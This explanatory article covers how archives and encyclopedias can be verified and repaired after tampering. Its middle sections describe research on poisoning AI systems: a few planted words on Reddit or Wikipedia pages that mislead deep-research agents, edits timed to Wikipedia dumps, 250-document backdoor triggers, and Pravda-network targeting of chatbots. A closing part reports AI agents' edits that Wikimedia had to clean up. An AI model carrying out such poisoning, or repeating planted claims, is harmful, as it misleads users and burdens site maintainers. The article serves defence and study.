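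When downloaded repeatedly, 88 per cent of the snapshots produced more than one hash, and about one in six of those produced a different hash every time. A hash can change without tampering. Archives add banners and rewrite links when they display a page, and they update the software that does this. An image may also fail to load one day and reappear the next. Any of these changes the hash of the whole page, even though the article reads the same.

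Nearly nine in ten archived snapshots eventually produce a hash mismatch, so a mismatch is almost no evidence of tampering. A matching hash is still excellent evidence that nothing has changed.

An editor checking an archived copy should compare the content that matters with a capture from another archive. On the Wayback Machine, adding "id_" after the date in a snapshot's address returns the file as the archive collected it, without the banner or rewritten links. The editor can extract the text from this file and from the other capture, ignore spacing and menus, and compare the rest. A changed advertisement is harmless, but if a figure is 40 milligrams in one copy and 400 in the other, someone has to find out whether the site changed its page between the two captures. Comparing the text does not reveal changes to a graph or photograph, so the editor has to compare images separately.

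Editors can also record hashes to check snapshots against later. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposes publishing a small file of hashes for each snapshot and saving copies in several other archives, where an intruder who breaks into the first archive can't reach them. A second version puts the hashes of many snapshots in one file, which made checking about 4.5 times as fast. Aturban's results suggest that the hashes should cover the collected file or the extracted text, not the displayed page.

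### Libraries that vote on their copies

LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system that began at Stanford University, repeats such comparisons automatically. Each library keeps its own copy of the same electronic journals. Every few months, a library's computer sends a new random number to a random sample of the other libraries' computers. Each of them hashes the number together with its copy of a journal and returns the result. Because the number is new each time, a library cannot reuse an old answer and has to hash the copy it holds now.

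If nearly all the results match the first library's, that library does nothing. If nearly all differ, it assumes its copy is damaged and fetches a replacement from one of the others. A mixed result should rarely happen by accident, so the system alerts a person.

Suppose an attacker controls 300 of 1,000 libraries, all holding the same falsified article. An honest library polls a sample of ten others and treats eight or more matching votes as decisive. The chance that at least eight of the ten belong to the attacker is only about 0.16 per cent. The chance that between three and seven do, which triggers an alarm, is 62 per cent. After five such polls, the chance of at least one alarm is 99 per cent.

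An attacker who started with control of only 50 libraries to avoid alarms would still set off about 11 in one round of voting. Each vote by an honest library would have only about a 1 per cent chance of raising an alarm, but there are 950 honest libraries. The attacker can't speed up the attack by calling extra votes, because each library decides for itself how often to vote.

The system's designers tested a version of this method in computer simulations published in 2003. Even very powerful attackers who kept trying for many years had only a small chance of doing irreparable damage before someone detected them. That result assumes that most libraries start with good copies and that attackers cannot take over most libraries at once. If every library runs the same software, a single flaw might let attackers do that.

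LOCKSS also has to deal with unstable hashes, because publishers often stamp a downloaded article with the library's name and the date. The software removes such text before hashing. LOCKSS suits journals, which many libraries hold in the same form, but it doesn't help with a web snapshot that only one archive made.

### Signed captures and timestamps

An archive can sign a page when it captures it. Webrecorder, a group that develops free archiving software, has published a signing method for WACZ files, which pack a captured page and all its parts into one file. The file lists a hash for each part, and the signature covers the list. Anyone can then check a copy without contacting the archive, even if the archive has closed.

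The value of a signature depends on who signed. Under Webrecorder's method, an organisation can sign under its web address and add a timestamp, or an individual can sign with a key that doesn't reveal their name. An anonymous signer may have edited the page before signing it.

The encrypted connection between a browser and a website assures the reader that a page came from the site, but it does not let the reader prove this to anyone else. The browser and the site share the keys that protect the data, so the reader could forge a convincing recording afterwards. A few experimental tools prevent this by involving a third party in the connection, but an outsider then has to trust that the third party did not help with a forgery.

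*Proposal for a dedicated archive site for Wikipedia* (2026), a post on Legoktm's blog, suggests a simpler safeguard, in which editors would capture pages in their own browsers and upload them under their Wikipedia accounts. If someone falsified a capture, other editors could check everything else from the same account. A dishonest site would also find it harder to recognise thousands of ordinary browsers than one archive's 19 addresses. But an attacker could use sockpuppets to upload false captures, so important pages would still need captures from several established editors. When it was posted in August, the proposal was only an idea, and Legoktm knew of no other replacement for archive.today that had appeared.

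In 2017, Peter Todd, who created OpenTimestamps, used a single Bitcoin transaction to timestamp hashes of about 750 million files held by the Internet Archive. Each timestamp covers a stored file, so it does not protect a page that the archive assembles from many files.

### Rescue copies of US government data

Signed copies became more important in 2025, when US agencies changed health datasets without recording the changes. That February, Harvard's Library Innovation Lab released copies of more than 311,000 datasets linked from data.gov, the federal government's data catalogue. The lab had gathered the 16-terabyte collection during 2024 and 2025, and added digital signatures and a record of where each dataset came from.

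These signatures let a researcher get the files from any mirror and check that they match what Harvard collected. They don't show whether the agency had already changed the data before Harvard copied it. A researcher studying changes made after 20 January 2025 should check whether the lab collected the dataset before or after that date. The lab depended on the catalogue's links, so the collection could miss data that an agency kept behind a search form.

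The "gender" column in the veterans' dataset, for example, became "sex" in March 2025. A researcher with a signed copy from February could prove that the heading had changed and recover the original. Someone with only an unsigned copy would have to persuade others that they had not edited it themselves. Other groups also saved government material, including a coalition of libraries that has captured federal websites at the end of every presidential term since 2008. If two independently collected archives contain the same numbers, researchers do not have to rely entirely on either signature.

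### Copies made before AI text was common

A snapshot of an encyclopedia article from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is very unlikely to contain a false claim from a campaign run by AI agents, because few people could then produce convincing text in bulk with a language model. The same is true of sources published before that date. If ten independent publications from 2019 gave a drug's dose limit as 40 milligrams, an attacker who floods the web with sham articles today cannot change the figure in those ten.

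Some people compare these copies to low-background steel, which scientists use in sensitive instruments because it was made before nuclear tests contaminated the air. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming started a website that lists collections of text from before the spread of AI writing. The list includes old Wikipedia dumps and the Arctic Code Vault, a copy of public code that GitHub made in February 2020 and stored in a disused mine in Norway.

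A maintainer can use such a copy to decide what to check first. If an article has listed a dose of 40 milligrams since 2019 and a new account changes it to 400, the old figure is a reason to ask for strong evidence, but not to reject the change automatically, because regulators do revise doses. Old copies also contain many falsehoods written by people. Zhemao's invented Russian history was still on Chinese Wikipedia in early 2022, so a dump from then would include it.

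The copy's date also needs proof, such as a timestamp made at the time or matching copies that several libraries have held since. Todd's 2017 timestamps are useful because they predate ChatGPT by five years.

### Recording what remains uncertain

An editor who has finished checking should write a short note and keep it with the evidence, so that the next person can see which checks are missing. For the invented regulator's page, the note might read:

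The Wayback Machine captured the regulator's page on 12 March 2019, and Common Crawl captured it independently nine days later. Both captured files give the limit as 40 milligrams, and the rest of their text is identical. The hashes of the displayed pages differ because the Wayback Machine adds a banner. Neither capture has a signature or an outside timestamp. If the page on the regulator's server was false in March 2019, both archives would have saved the false version. Nobody has yet compared the figure with the printed prescribing information.

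## Limiting what a false entry does to AI systems that read it

A false entry reaches users of AI systems in two ways. In live retrieval, the system searches the web when someone asks a question and writes its answer from the pages it finds. In training, a developer feeds stored copies of web pages to a language model, which can later answer from what it learned without looking anything up.

How long a false entry affects an AI system depends on how the system uses it. If an editor corrects a false drug dose, a system that searches the web live will find the right one as soon as search engines index the change. A model trained on the false version may keep it until the developer trains a new one. A falsehood that was online for ten minutes can therefore last for years if someone copied the page for training data in that time.

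### Misleading a research agent with 13 words

A deep-research agent splits a question into many web searches, reads the results and writes a report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that these searches often lead back to the same few pages, so running many of them does not necessarily dilute a single false page. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as dating apps and cancelling a broadband contract, to three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages retrieved came from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Each system retrieved some of these pages for more than one question in at least ten of the 11 topics. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

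For each system and topic, the researchers chose the editable page that came up most often and added about 13 words promoting something that does not exist. One addition, to a Reddit page, recommended Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, for Mexican food near Austin. Co-STORM's report then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the page.

The researchers' software intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added the words, leaving the live pages unchanged. This protected the public, but it assumed that the words would stay online long enough for a search engine to find them, and that the engine would include them in the short extract it shows with each result. A real attacker would probably succeed less often, because a moderator might delete the words first.

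The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 per cent as the share of reports that cited the planted text. According to its detailed results, these figures are the share of reports that mentioned the invented product or service, counting only runs in which the agent had retrieved the altered page. The chance of a mention in any run is

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention given exposure).

For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or about 31 per cent.

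| System | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Share of those runs with a mention | Share of all runs with a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Altering three pages per topic raised the overall rate to between 33 and 46 per cent. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of extracts, and each targeted thread ended with about 130 planted words. The planted text made up at most 4 per cent of what the agents read, but 18 to 31 per cent of reports still mentioned the invention. Attackers can also rehearse such attacks cheaply, as Triedman told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that each run costs them two cents.

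These results are only indirect evidence about encyclopedias. Most of the editable pages were on Reddit, and Wikipedia was one of five sites that together supplied 6 to 9 per cent of them. The agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. Questions about weight-loss supplements led to almost no recurring editable pages, perhaps because health authorities' sites dominated the results. But when the researchers used 460 questions from online communities about supplements and other substances with little evidence behind them, 10 per cent of the reports mentioned an invented compound.

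Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on commercial agents without posting falsehoods on the live web, so they counted how often the agents cited editable sites. These sites made up 12.1 per cent of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent of those by OpenAI's equivalent. An operator's choice of sources can therefore greatly affect how much editable text its users rely on.

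### Filters that failed and the cost of blocking

Some earlier attacks used garbled text, which a filter can recognise because a language model assigns it a low probability. Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors of this kind on the planted sentences. The best scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter that removed improbable text would have removed honest contributions and kept the false ones.

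Looking for signs of tampering in the finished report did not work either. The attack changed only a sentence or two, so an attacked report differed less from its clean version than clean reports on the same topic differed from one another. An operator could ask a language model to screen every retrieved page, but the researchers estimated that this would increase the number of model calls by 33 to 61 per cent. They did not measure how much planted text the screening would catch.

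Blocking eight popular editable sites removed this route and lowered Co-STORM's average quality score only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The system also retrieved fewer pages per question, 10.2 instead of 12.5. However, another language model gave the scores, and the researchers warn that the scores mostly reflect how well the system writes, not which sources it uses. For questions about history or chemistry, blocking Wikipedia could remove the best free source. It also wouldn't stop the system from reading a false claim that someone had copied from Wikipedia to an ordinary website.

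### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

Developers usually train on Wikipedia's dumps rather than the live site. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could exploit this by predicting when an article would be copied into a dump. When they studied the dumps in 2022, Wikimedia's software copied the English articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, and the start time was public. An article copied 14 hours into one dump would be copied about 14 hours into the next. Most of the researchers' predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

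An attacker could therefore falsify an article shortly before the software copied it. Even if an editor undid the change soon afterwards, the false version would stay in that dump. The researchers compared their predictions with how quickly editors had undone past edits, and estimated that such timing could have put false text into 6.5 per cent of English articles. Across the other language editions they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent.

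The researchers made no edits, and they acknowledged that account blocks and limits would stop anyone from tampering on that scale. An attacker targeting a few drug articles would face much less resistance. Wikimedia has since introduced new dumps, so the timings from 2022 may no longer apply, but any predictable copying schedule creates the same weakness.

### How many false documents a model has to read

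Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that 250 planted documents were enough to influence models of every size tested, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made large models very hard to influence.

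The planted documents trained the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. Nothing else in the training data contradicted this association, because the phrase was invented, whereas thousands of genuine pages may contradict a false dose for a common drug. A defender therefore cannot infer from the figure of 250 how many false entries would change a model's answer to a factual question. The number is probably higher for well-covered subjects and may be lower for obscure ones.

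Planted text also has to pass the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this for comments on ordinary web pages. They detected comments on 3.4 per cent of pages. Of the comments they planted in stored copies, 71.9 per cent survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final collection.

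The researchers then trained small models on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose of this text, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. Further training to follow instructions, which chatbots also receive, reduced that increase to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the increase than smaller ones, but the largest had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

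Wikipedia made up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in the collection that Graf and colleagues examined, though developers often give it extra weight. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare. They trained a small model on text from these edits and an equal number of unrelated Wikipedia passages. In all five runs, the ten passages with the most influence on animal-welfare questions came from the group's edits.

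The experiment is weak evidence for the paper's claim that a handful of volunteers can shape AI systems. Half the passages in it came from the campaign, and the others were not about animal welfare. The researchers did not test what a chatbot would say, and one of them belongs to the group. The edits were also accurate and within Wikipedia's rules, so they were advocacy, not tampering.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) gave eight models further training that included 1,000 false statements about each chosen country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital 96 to 100 per cent of the time. Tian and Rizoiu also used the models' yes-or-no answers about groups of cities to pick a capital from eight cards. Compared with training on true statements, training on false ones raised the share of picks that landed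 on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

The reverse also happened in a test with half as many false statements. The smallest model switched from the right card to the planted one 63 times, and in 26 of those cases it still favoured the true capital when asked directly. A developer who checks a model only by asking for the correct dose could therefore miss a false entry's effect on advice that depends on the dose.

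### Whether the Pravda network has shaped chatbot answers

The best-known real campaign is that of the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin websites to which Wikipedia had more than 1,900 links in 2025. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* adds that they correctly identified the claims as disinformation in 48 per cent of answers, and that 18 per cent were inconclusive. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, was deliberately targeting AI systems. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist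 in Moscow, who had told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure. They repeatedly put 13 prompts to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, and only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 per cent, contained links to the network, but only four of those used the links to support the falsehood. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that matched the network's own stories and that reputable media had not covered. The researchers blamed these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, rather than successful manipulation. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for choosing obscure ones.

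The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Both studies asked about known disinformation, so neither figure is the chance that an ordinary user will see a false claim. The later study is more open about its methods, but its 13 English prompts are a small sample. Both tests are also more than a year old.

Riddle, a site that publishes analysis of Russia, argues that data voids and manipulation are compatible explanations. A propagandist can choose a subject because nobody else has written about it. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes how false stories repeated across fringe sites can fill such a gap until AI systems pick them up. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids.

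There is fairly good evidence that chatbots find the network's pages through live searches on obscure subjects. The evidence that the pages have changed what models learn in training is much weaker, because a link to a Pravda site in an answer shows only that the chatbot found the page. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers still filtered the network's sites out of the training data as a precaution.

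The entries in a reference work most at risk are those on subjects that few other sources cover. Millions of accurate pages about Paris can offset a false statement about the city, but there were none to offset Zhemao's entry on an invented silver mine.

### Circular sourcing

In circular sourcing, other publications repeat a false entry and an editor then cites them as evidence for it. For example, newspapers repeated Wikipedia's false claim about Joe Streater's part in a basketball scandal, so a reader who checked those reports would have found apparent confirmation. AI systems can shorten this process. If a chatbot repeats a false drug dose from an entry and somebody publishes its answer as a health article, the next chatbot or editor finds two sources that agree.

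DFRLab found Pravda network links on Wikipedia and material from the network in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The answers did not mention the network's ties to Russia. DFRLab did not establish that the material had reached the chatbots through Wikipedia.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated a chatbot reading its own work. They had a model answer a question from real web pages, turned the answer into an article, and added the article to the sources for the next round. After many rounds, the model gave essentially the same answer every time in 80 per cent of 1,528 simulations. In one version, this was true at the start for 3 per cent of the questions comparing products or other named things, and replacing a single source raised the share to 23 per cent. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the sources would predict.

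The simulations used questions about opinions and recommendations, such as the best video games, so they show that answers can become uniform but not that false facts can become accepted. They also assumed that people would keep publishing the model's answers. Still, they give a reason to expect that a chatbot will rely too heavily on a page that repeats the chatbot's own earlier mistake.

Pages written with AI are now common enough for this to matter. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that 24 per cent of web pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6 per cent on the most heavily linked sites. Druck and Smith, of the marketing firm Graphite, put the share among pages that ChatGPT cited at 38.9 per cent in January and 42.7 per cent in June. The estimates are not directly comparable,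 because Visokay and colleagues corrected for their detectors' mistakes, while Druck and Smith reported what one detector flagged, mostly on pages cited in response to questions comparing products and services.

If ten AI-written pages all took a fact from one encyclopedia entry, their agreement adds no evidence. The entry's version history can help identify such copies because it shows when the fact changed. If an account changed a drug's listed dose from 40 to 400 milligrams on 3 March, an April health article that gives 400 should not count as support unless it cites independent evidence.

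### What an operator can do

An operator whose system searches the web can have it compare the current version of an encyclopedia page with an older one. If a drug's page lists the same dose as it did a month ago, the system has some protection against a recent false edit. If the dose has changed, the system can look up the regulator's figure or tell the user that the sources differ.

Waiting before using new edits works well against vandalism. Carlini and colleagues found that when editors reverted an edit, they did so within five minutes about half the time and within a day 90 per cent of the time. These figures exclude edits that were never reverted. Most of Magnus's isolated, plausible falsehoods lasted two days, so a one-day delay would stop most timed vandalism but let through much careful tampering.

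An AI system should require two independent sources for claims that could hurt someone. This check also helps when an attacker has corrupted a specialised resource, such as a medical knowledge graph that a single false abstract could distort. The system may find only one source on an obscure subject, and it should then disclose this in its answer.

Organisations that publish snapshots for training can copy pages in random order so that attackers cannot time their edits. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If a dump takes 24 hours in random order, the share of articles protected from a short-lived false edit is about

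1 − 2.5/24 = 0.90,

or 90 per cent. This assumes that the attacker does not keep restoring the false text. A more thorough method is to hold the snapshot for a day or more and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Accepting corrections from everyone would let an attacker use the waiting period to remove true statements.

Developers can also compare snapshots taken months apart. Graf and colleagues suggest treating newly added comments as riskier than the rest of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They did not test how much either measure would help. Wikipedia's version histories allow a finer comparison, because developers can see how long each sentence has been in the article.

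Some training collections are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can change what developers download by buying a listed domain that its owner has abandoned. The publisher can counter this by listing a hash for each file, which lets developers reject any file that has changed. Carlini and colleagues found that this also rejects many legitimate files. Of 2.9 million images from one 2018 collection that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The others often failed to match because a site had resized or re-encoded them.

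A developer who learns that a false entry got into a model's training data should test both whether the model can state the false claim and how it uses it. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Some of those answers left out the inflated number, so a test that looked only for "183" would have missed them.

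## Repairing a reference work after tampering

A maintainer who finds one planted statement rarely knows how many others there are. Correcting it and moving on leaves the rest in place and may warn the attacker. The following order of work suits encyclopedias, code repositories and scientific databases:

1. Stop further writes. Block the accounts involved and cancel any stolen passwords or keys. If the changes are still spreading, make the whole work read-only.
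2. Preserve the evidence. Save the false entries, the version history and the server logs somewhere the attacker cannot reach, and timestamp their hashes. Wikipedia's CheckUser records expire after about three months, so this can't wait.
3. Find everything the same actor touched, including templates, build instructions, approvals of other people's changes, and linked accounts.
4. Decide whether to revert all of it or review each change.
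5. Notify the people and organisations that copied the data.
6. Publish what happened, with a list of the affected entries.

A false drug dose should not stay up while this happens. Saving a copy of the page takes a minute, and then an editor can correct the dose.

### The script that spread on Wikimedia's sites in March 2026

Wikimedia had to carry out most of these steps in a hurry on 5 March 2026. Its sites let each editor keep a page of personal scripts, small programs that run in that editor's browser. Each site also has a shared page of scripts that run for everyone. On English Wikipedia, only 15 people can edit the shared page, according to The Signpost.

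In 2024 a user stored a vandalism script on Russian Wikipedia. A volunteer's reconstruction in Wikimedia Phabricator's *The wikis are currently read-only* traces the script to attacks on two other Russian-language wikis in 2023. In March 2026 a Wikimedia employee testing user-written scripts accidentally loaded it, along with many others, from an account with extensive powers. The script copied itself to the shared page of Meta, the projects' discussion site. It then ran for logged-in people who opened the site, with whatever powers their accounts had.

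Abrams (2026), in *Wikipedia hit by self*, counted about 3,996 pages altered by a JavaScript worm and about 85 users whose personal scripts it had replaced. The worm ran for 23 minutes, according to the Wikimedia Foundation, as reported in VPNCentral's *Wikipedia briefly locked editing after malicious JavaScript worm vandalized Meta-Wiki*. If all the alterations happened in that time, the worm changed about 170 pages a minute.

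Wikimedia staff made all the wikis read-only for about an hour and switched off custom scripts everywhere. They undid the changes through the wiki itself instead of rolling back the database, so nobody lost a saved edit. Wikimedia Phabricator's *User and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026) shows that custom scripts came back the same day, but with new limits on loading material from other websites. The limits broke some editing tools, including two popular ones for articles about music.

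The incident resembled the storage route because it abused a staff account's powers. But the script worked through the normal editing interface and could not reach the database, so each change appeared in the version history and staff could undo it. If an intruder had altered the stored data directly, the history would have been suspect, and the maintainer would have needed a copy from before the break-in. Restoring that copy would erase every legitimate change made since. If the break-in went undiscovered for a week, that would be about a million edits on English Wikipedia. It is better to compare the live records with the old copy and repair only those that predate the break-in and no longer match. Records added after the break-in need a separate check.

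Volunteers disagreed with staff's decision to hide the versions of the employee's script page that listed what the account had loaded. One volunteer asked on Wikimedia Phabricator for these versions to be made visible again and for an audit of every script on the list, because any of the scripts could have installed a hidden program to capture passwords. Another developer thought such a program extremely unlikely but agreed that checking the logs would be prudent, and said that staff were discussing it in a private task. Maintainers who hide dangerous code to stop others from running it by mistake should still give a copy to a few trusted outsiders, who can check whether staff missed anything.

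The Signpost also criticizes the official statement, which gave few details of what had happened. The Signpost could not establish why staff were testing on the live site with such a powerful account. The script tried to load more code from a web address that no longer existed. If someone had still controlled that address, they could have run any code in the browsers of Wikimedia's most trusted users.

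### Reverting everything or reviewing each change

Wikimedia could safely undo everything the script did because none of its edits were useful. A human attacker, or an agent building a good reputation, will usually have done a lot of honest work too, so undoing everything would also remove that work.

Suppose an account has made 5,000 edits, of which 250 (5 per cent) are false and 4,750 are sound. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take 250 hours, or an hour for each false edit found. Ten volunteers who each give two hours a day would need 12 or 13 days. If each edit has to be checked properly against its source, at 15 minutes each, the total rises to 1,250 hours. Reverting everything is quick but discards the 4,750 sound edits.

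The two costs can be compared in minutes of work. Let *t* be the time needed to review an edit, *p* the share of edits that are false, and *v* the average time somebody would need to redo a sound edit. Reviewing costs less than reverting when

*t* < (1 − *p*)*v*.

If each edit takes three minutes to review and 5 per cent of the edits are false, reviewing them takes less time than reverting them all and redoing the sound ones, provided an average sound edit would take more than about 3.2 minutes to redo. Most new paragraphs would take longer than that, but most comma corrections would not. If 90 per cent of the edits were false, the threshold would rise to 30 minutes.

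This formula leaves out the harm that false entries do during the review. When a false entry could injure someone, the maintainer should revert first and then restore the edits that pass review. This takes as many hours as an ordinary review, but readers don't see the false entries in the meantime. Reverting code means returning to the last version that people have good reason to trust. A database can withhold the suspect data while keeping the entry visible, as the Cambridge crystallographers did with structures from a paper mill.

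Reverting all of an account's edits is right when the account seems to have existed only for tampering, or when nobody can check the edits with reasonable effort. Reviewing each edit is better when a long-standing contributor did a lot of valuable work and the false edits are unlikely to hurt anyone. Linux's developers reviewed the University of Minnesota's 435 earlier changes and found most of them correct.

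A mass revert of an account's edits can restore other people's vandalism that the account had removed. An editor brought back some of Gregory Kohs's planted errors this way. Older edits are harder to undo cleanly because other people have since edited the same sentences.

Reviewers don't know at the start that 5 per cent of the edits are false, so their first job is to check a random sample. Reviewing 200 of the 5,000 edits takes ten hours. If ten are false, the true share is probably between 2.7 and 9 per cent, or roughly 140 to 450 edits in total. That range is narrow enough to show that the account was neither nearly harmless nor used almost entirely for tampering.

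The sample can also show which kinds of edits are likely to be false. Suppose all ten false edits changed a number, a name or a citation, and that 1,000 of the account's edits did the same. Reviewing those 1,000 takes 50 hours. The maintainer can then check 200 of the other 4,000 in another ten hours. If all 200 are correct, there are probably no more than about 60 false edits left among the 4,000. The whole job takes about 70 hours instead of 250, though it could miss some false edits.

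### The ADL's claim that nobody reviewed banned editors' work

Blocking an account does not undo its earlier edits. In October 2026 the Anti-Defamation League argued in *Damage Done* that Wikipedia had left such edits in place in articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. According to Israel National News, the ADL found that six editors had been banned from the topic and three from the whole site, but nobody had systematically reviewed their work.

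The ADL reported that 91 per cent of the text one banned editor had added to six prominent articles, including those on Hamas, Zionism and the Gaza war, was still there. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how much of other editors' text survives on the same pages. The figure also excludes deletions. The ADL separately reported that the editor had removed forensic evidence of atrocities, including sexual violence, from the article on the Gaza war, and that nobody had restored it. A review of a banned editor's work therefore has to cover deletions as well as additions.

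Another of the ADL's figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Its list has 19 active accounts, eight from the 2025 report and 11 new. The ADL reported that the 11 new ones had made the most recent edit to about six in ten of the 229 articles that at least two of the listed accounts had edited, and it described the latest edit as effectively the page's current text. But the latest edit may only fix a comma on a page written through hundreds of earlier edits. If the ADL compared the 19 accounts only with one another, the 11 would hold the latest edit on 58 per cent of the articles just by being as active as the other eight. If it compared them with all editors, six in ten is a high share, but it doesn't show that their edits were biased.

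The ADL also reported that coordinated activity had fallen by about 95 per cent since its first report, *Editing for Hate*, in March 2025. Researchers have disputed how the ADL identifies coordination. According to KVIA, the 2025 report compared 30 suspected editors with three other groups of 30, made up of active editors in general, editors of pages about US–China relations, and editors of the Israel–Hamas war page who had not broken the rules. In The Forward, a scholar whose research the ADL had cited said that the method was faulty and that the ADL had exaggerated the research's findings. A former co-author defended the report in a letter listed on The Forward's *Wikipedia* page. The Wikimedia Foundation's criticism of the ADL's data was also about the 2025 report, so it does not address the newer claim that banned editors' work went unreviewed.

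The ADL has a reason to want Wikipedia to look unreliable. Wikipedia's editors had already downgraded it as a source, which The Times of Israel's *Wikipedia rebuffs Jewish groups’ call to override editors’ move against ADL* describes as "a staggering blow", and the foundation declined to overrule them. This doesn't make the ADL's counts wrong, and anyone can check them against the public version histories.

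The ADL wants the Wikimedia Foundation to audit the banned editors' work. The Arbitration Committee banned them for conduct, so many of their edits may be accurate and a mass revert would be hard to justify. As a good start, reviewers with different views of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict could check a random sample of 200 of one editor's changes against their sources. At 15 minutes per change, this would take each reviewer 50 hours and would be a much better measure of accuracy than the share of the editor's text that survives.

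### Why corrections do not reach every copy

Correcting an entry changes only the original. Mirror sites, search engines' stored copies, downloaded datasets and other databases keep the false version until someone updates them.

Errors corrected in Wikipedia can remain in Grokipedia, a large AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. The Signpost describes research showing that some Grokipedia articles carry a notice that they come from Wikipedia, and that Grokipedia is more likely to reproduce very popular pages without rewriting them. If one of those pages contained a false dose on the day it was copied, correcting Wikipedia later would not have corrected Grokipedia. Errors in rewritten articles are harder to trace, because a search for the original sentence may not find them.

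Science has the best measurements of how slowly corrections spread, because journals publish dated retractions. Hsiao and Schneider's *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4 per cent) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the others were probably written before the retraction appeared, but the study also found that retraction hardly changed how people cited a paper. On Wikipedia, too, citations that don't mention the retraction typically last for years.

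Some tools now show users corrections they haven't looked for. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scientific papers, made the Retraction Watch database free to use in 2023. Zotero, a free program for managing references, warns users when a paper in their collection has been retracted, and a bot on English Wikipedia marks citations of retracted papers. An editor still has to decide, without relying on the retracted paper, whether the sentence citing it is true.

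GitHub can alert projects that depend on a package with a known security flaw, and npm's installer can check a project's packages against a list of such flaws. Both work because each project keeps a list of the packages it uses. Most people who copy a table from a scientific database keep no similar list of the data they use, so database maintainers should at least ask large users to register for notices.

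A useful notice contains the entry's permanent identifier, the false and correct values, and the exact times when the false value appeared and disappeared. If a dose was wrong from 3 to 20 March, anyone who copied the page on 10 March knows to replace it. The notice should be in a form that software can read, because a company with millions of copied entries will not check 250 of them by hand. After the Wikimedia Foundation investigated OpenAI's agents, it published a data file of their edits, which other sites can search for similar activity.

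### Who pays for the repair

The people who run the reference work usually pay for repairs. If Wikipedia had to hire reviewers at $30 an hour, the 250-hour review would cost $7,500. Volunteers would do it for free, but they would have less time for other articles.

The foundation complained in October that its employees increasingly had to "clean up the mess left behind by AI agents", according to Greig. It said AI companies were not doing enough to secure their systems and that "that burden is falling onto everyone else", including smaller organisations. It wanted website owners, at a minimum, to be able to identify AI companies' systems easily and choose how those systems use their sites. Identification would make it much easier to find everything one company's agents had touched, but would not help against an attacker who runs a model privately and hides it.

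At a US Senate hearing around the same time, members of both parties suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause. A site owner who hopes to recover costs should record the hours spent on repairs from the first day and keep the evidence connecting the edits to a company.

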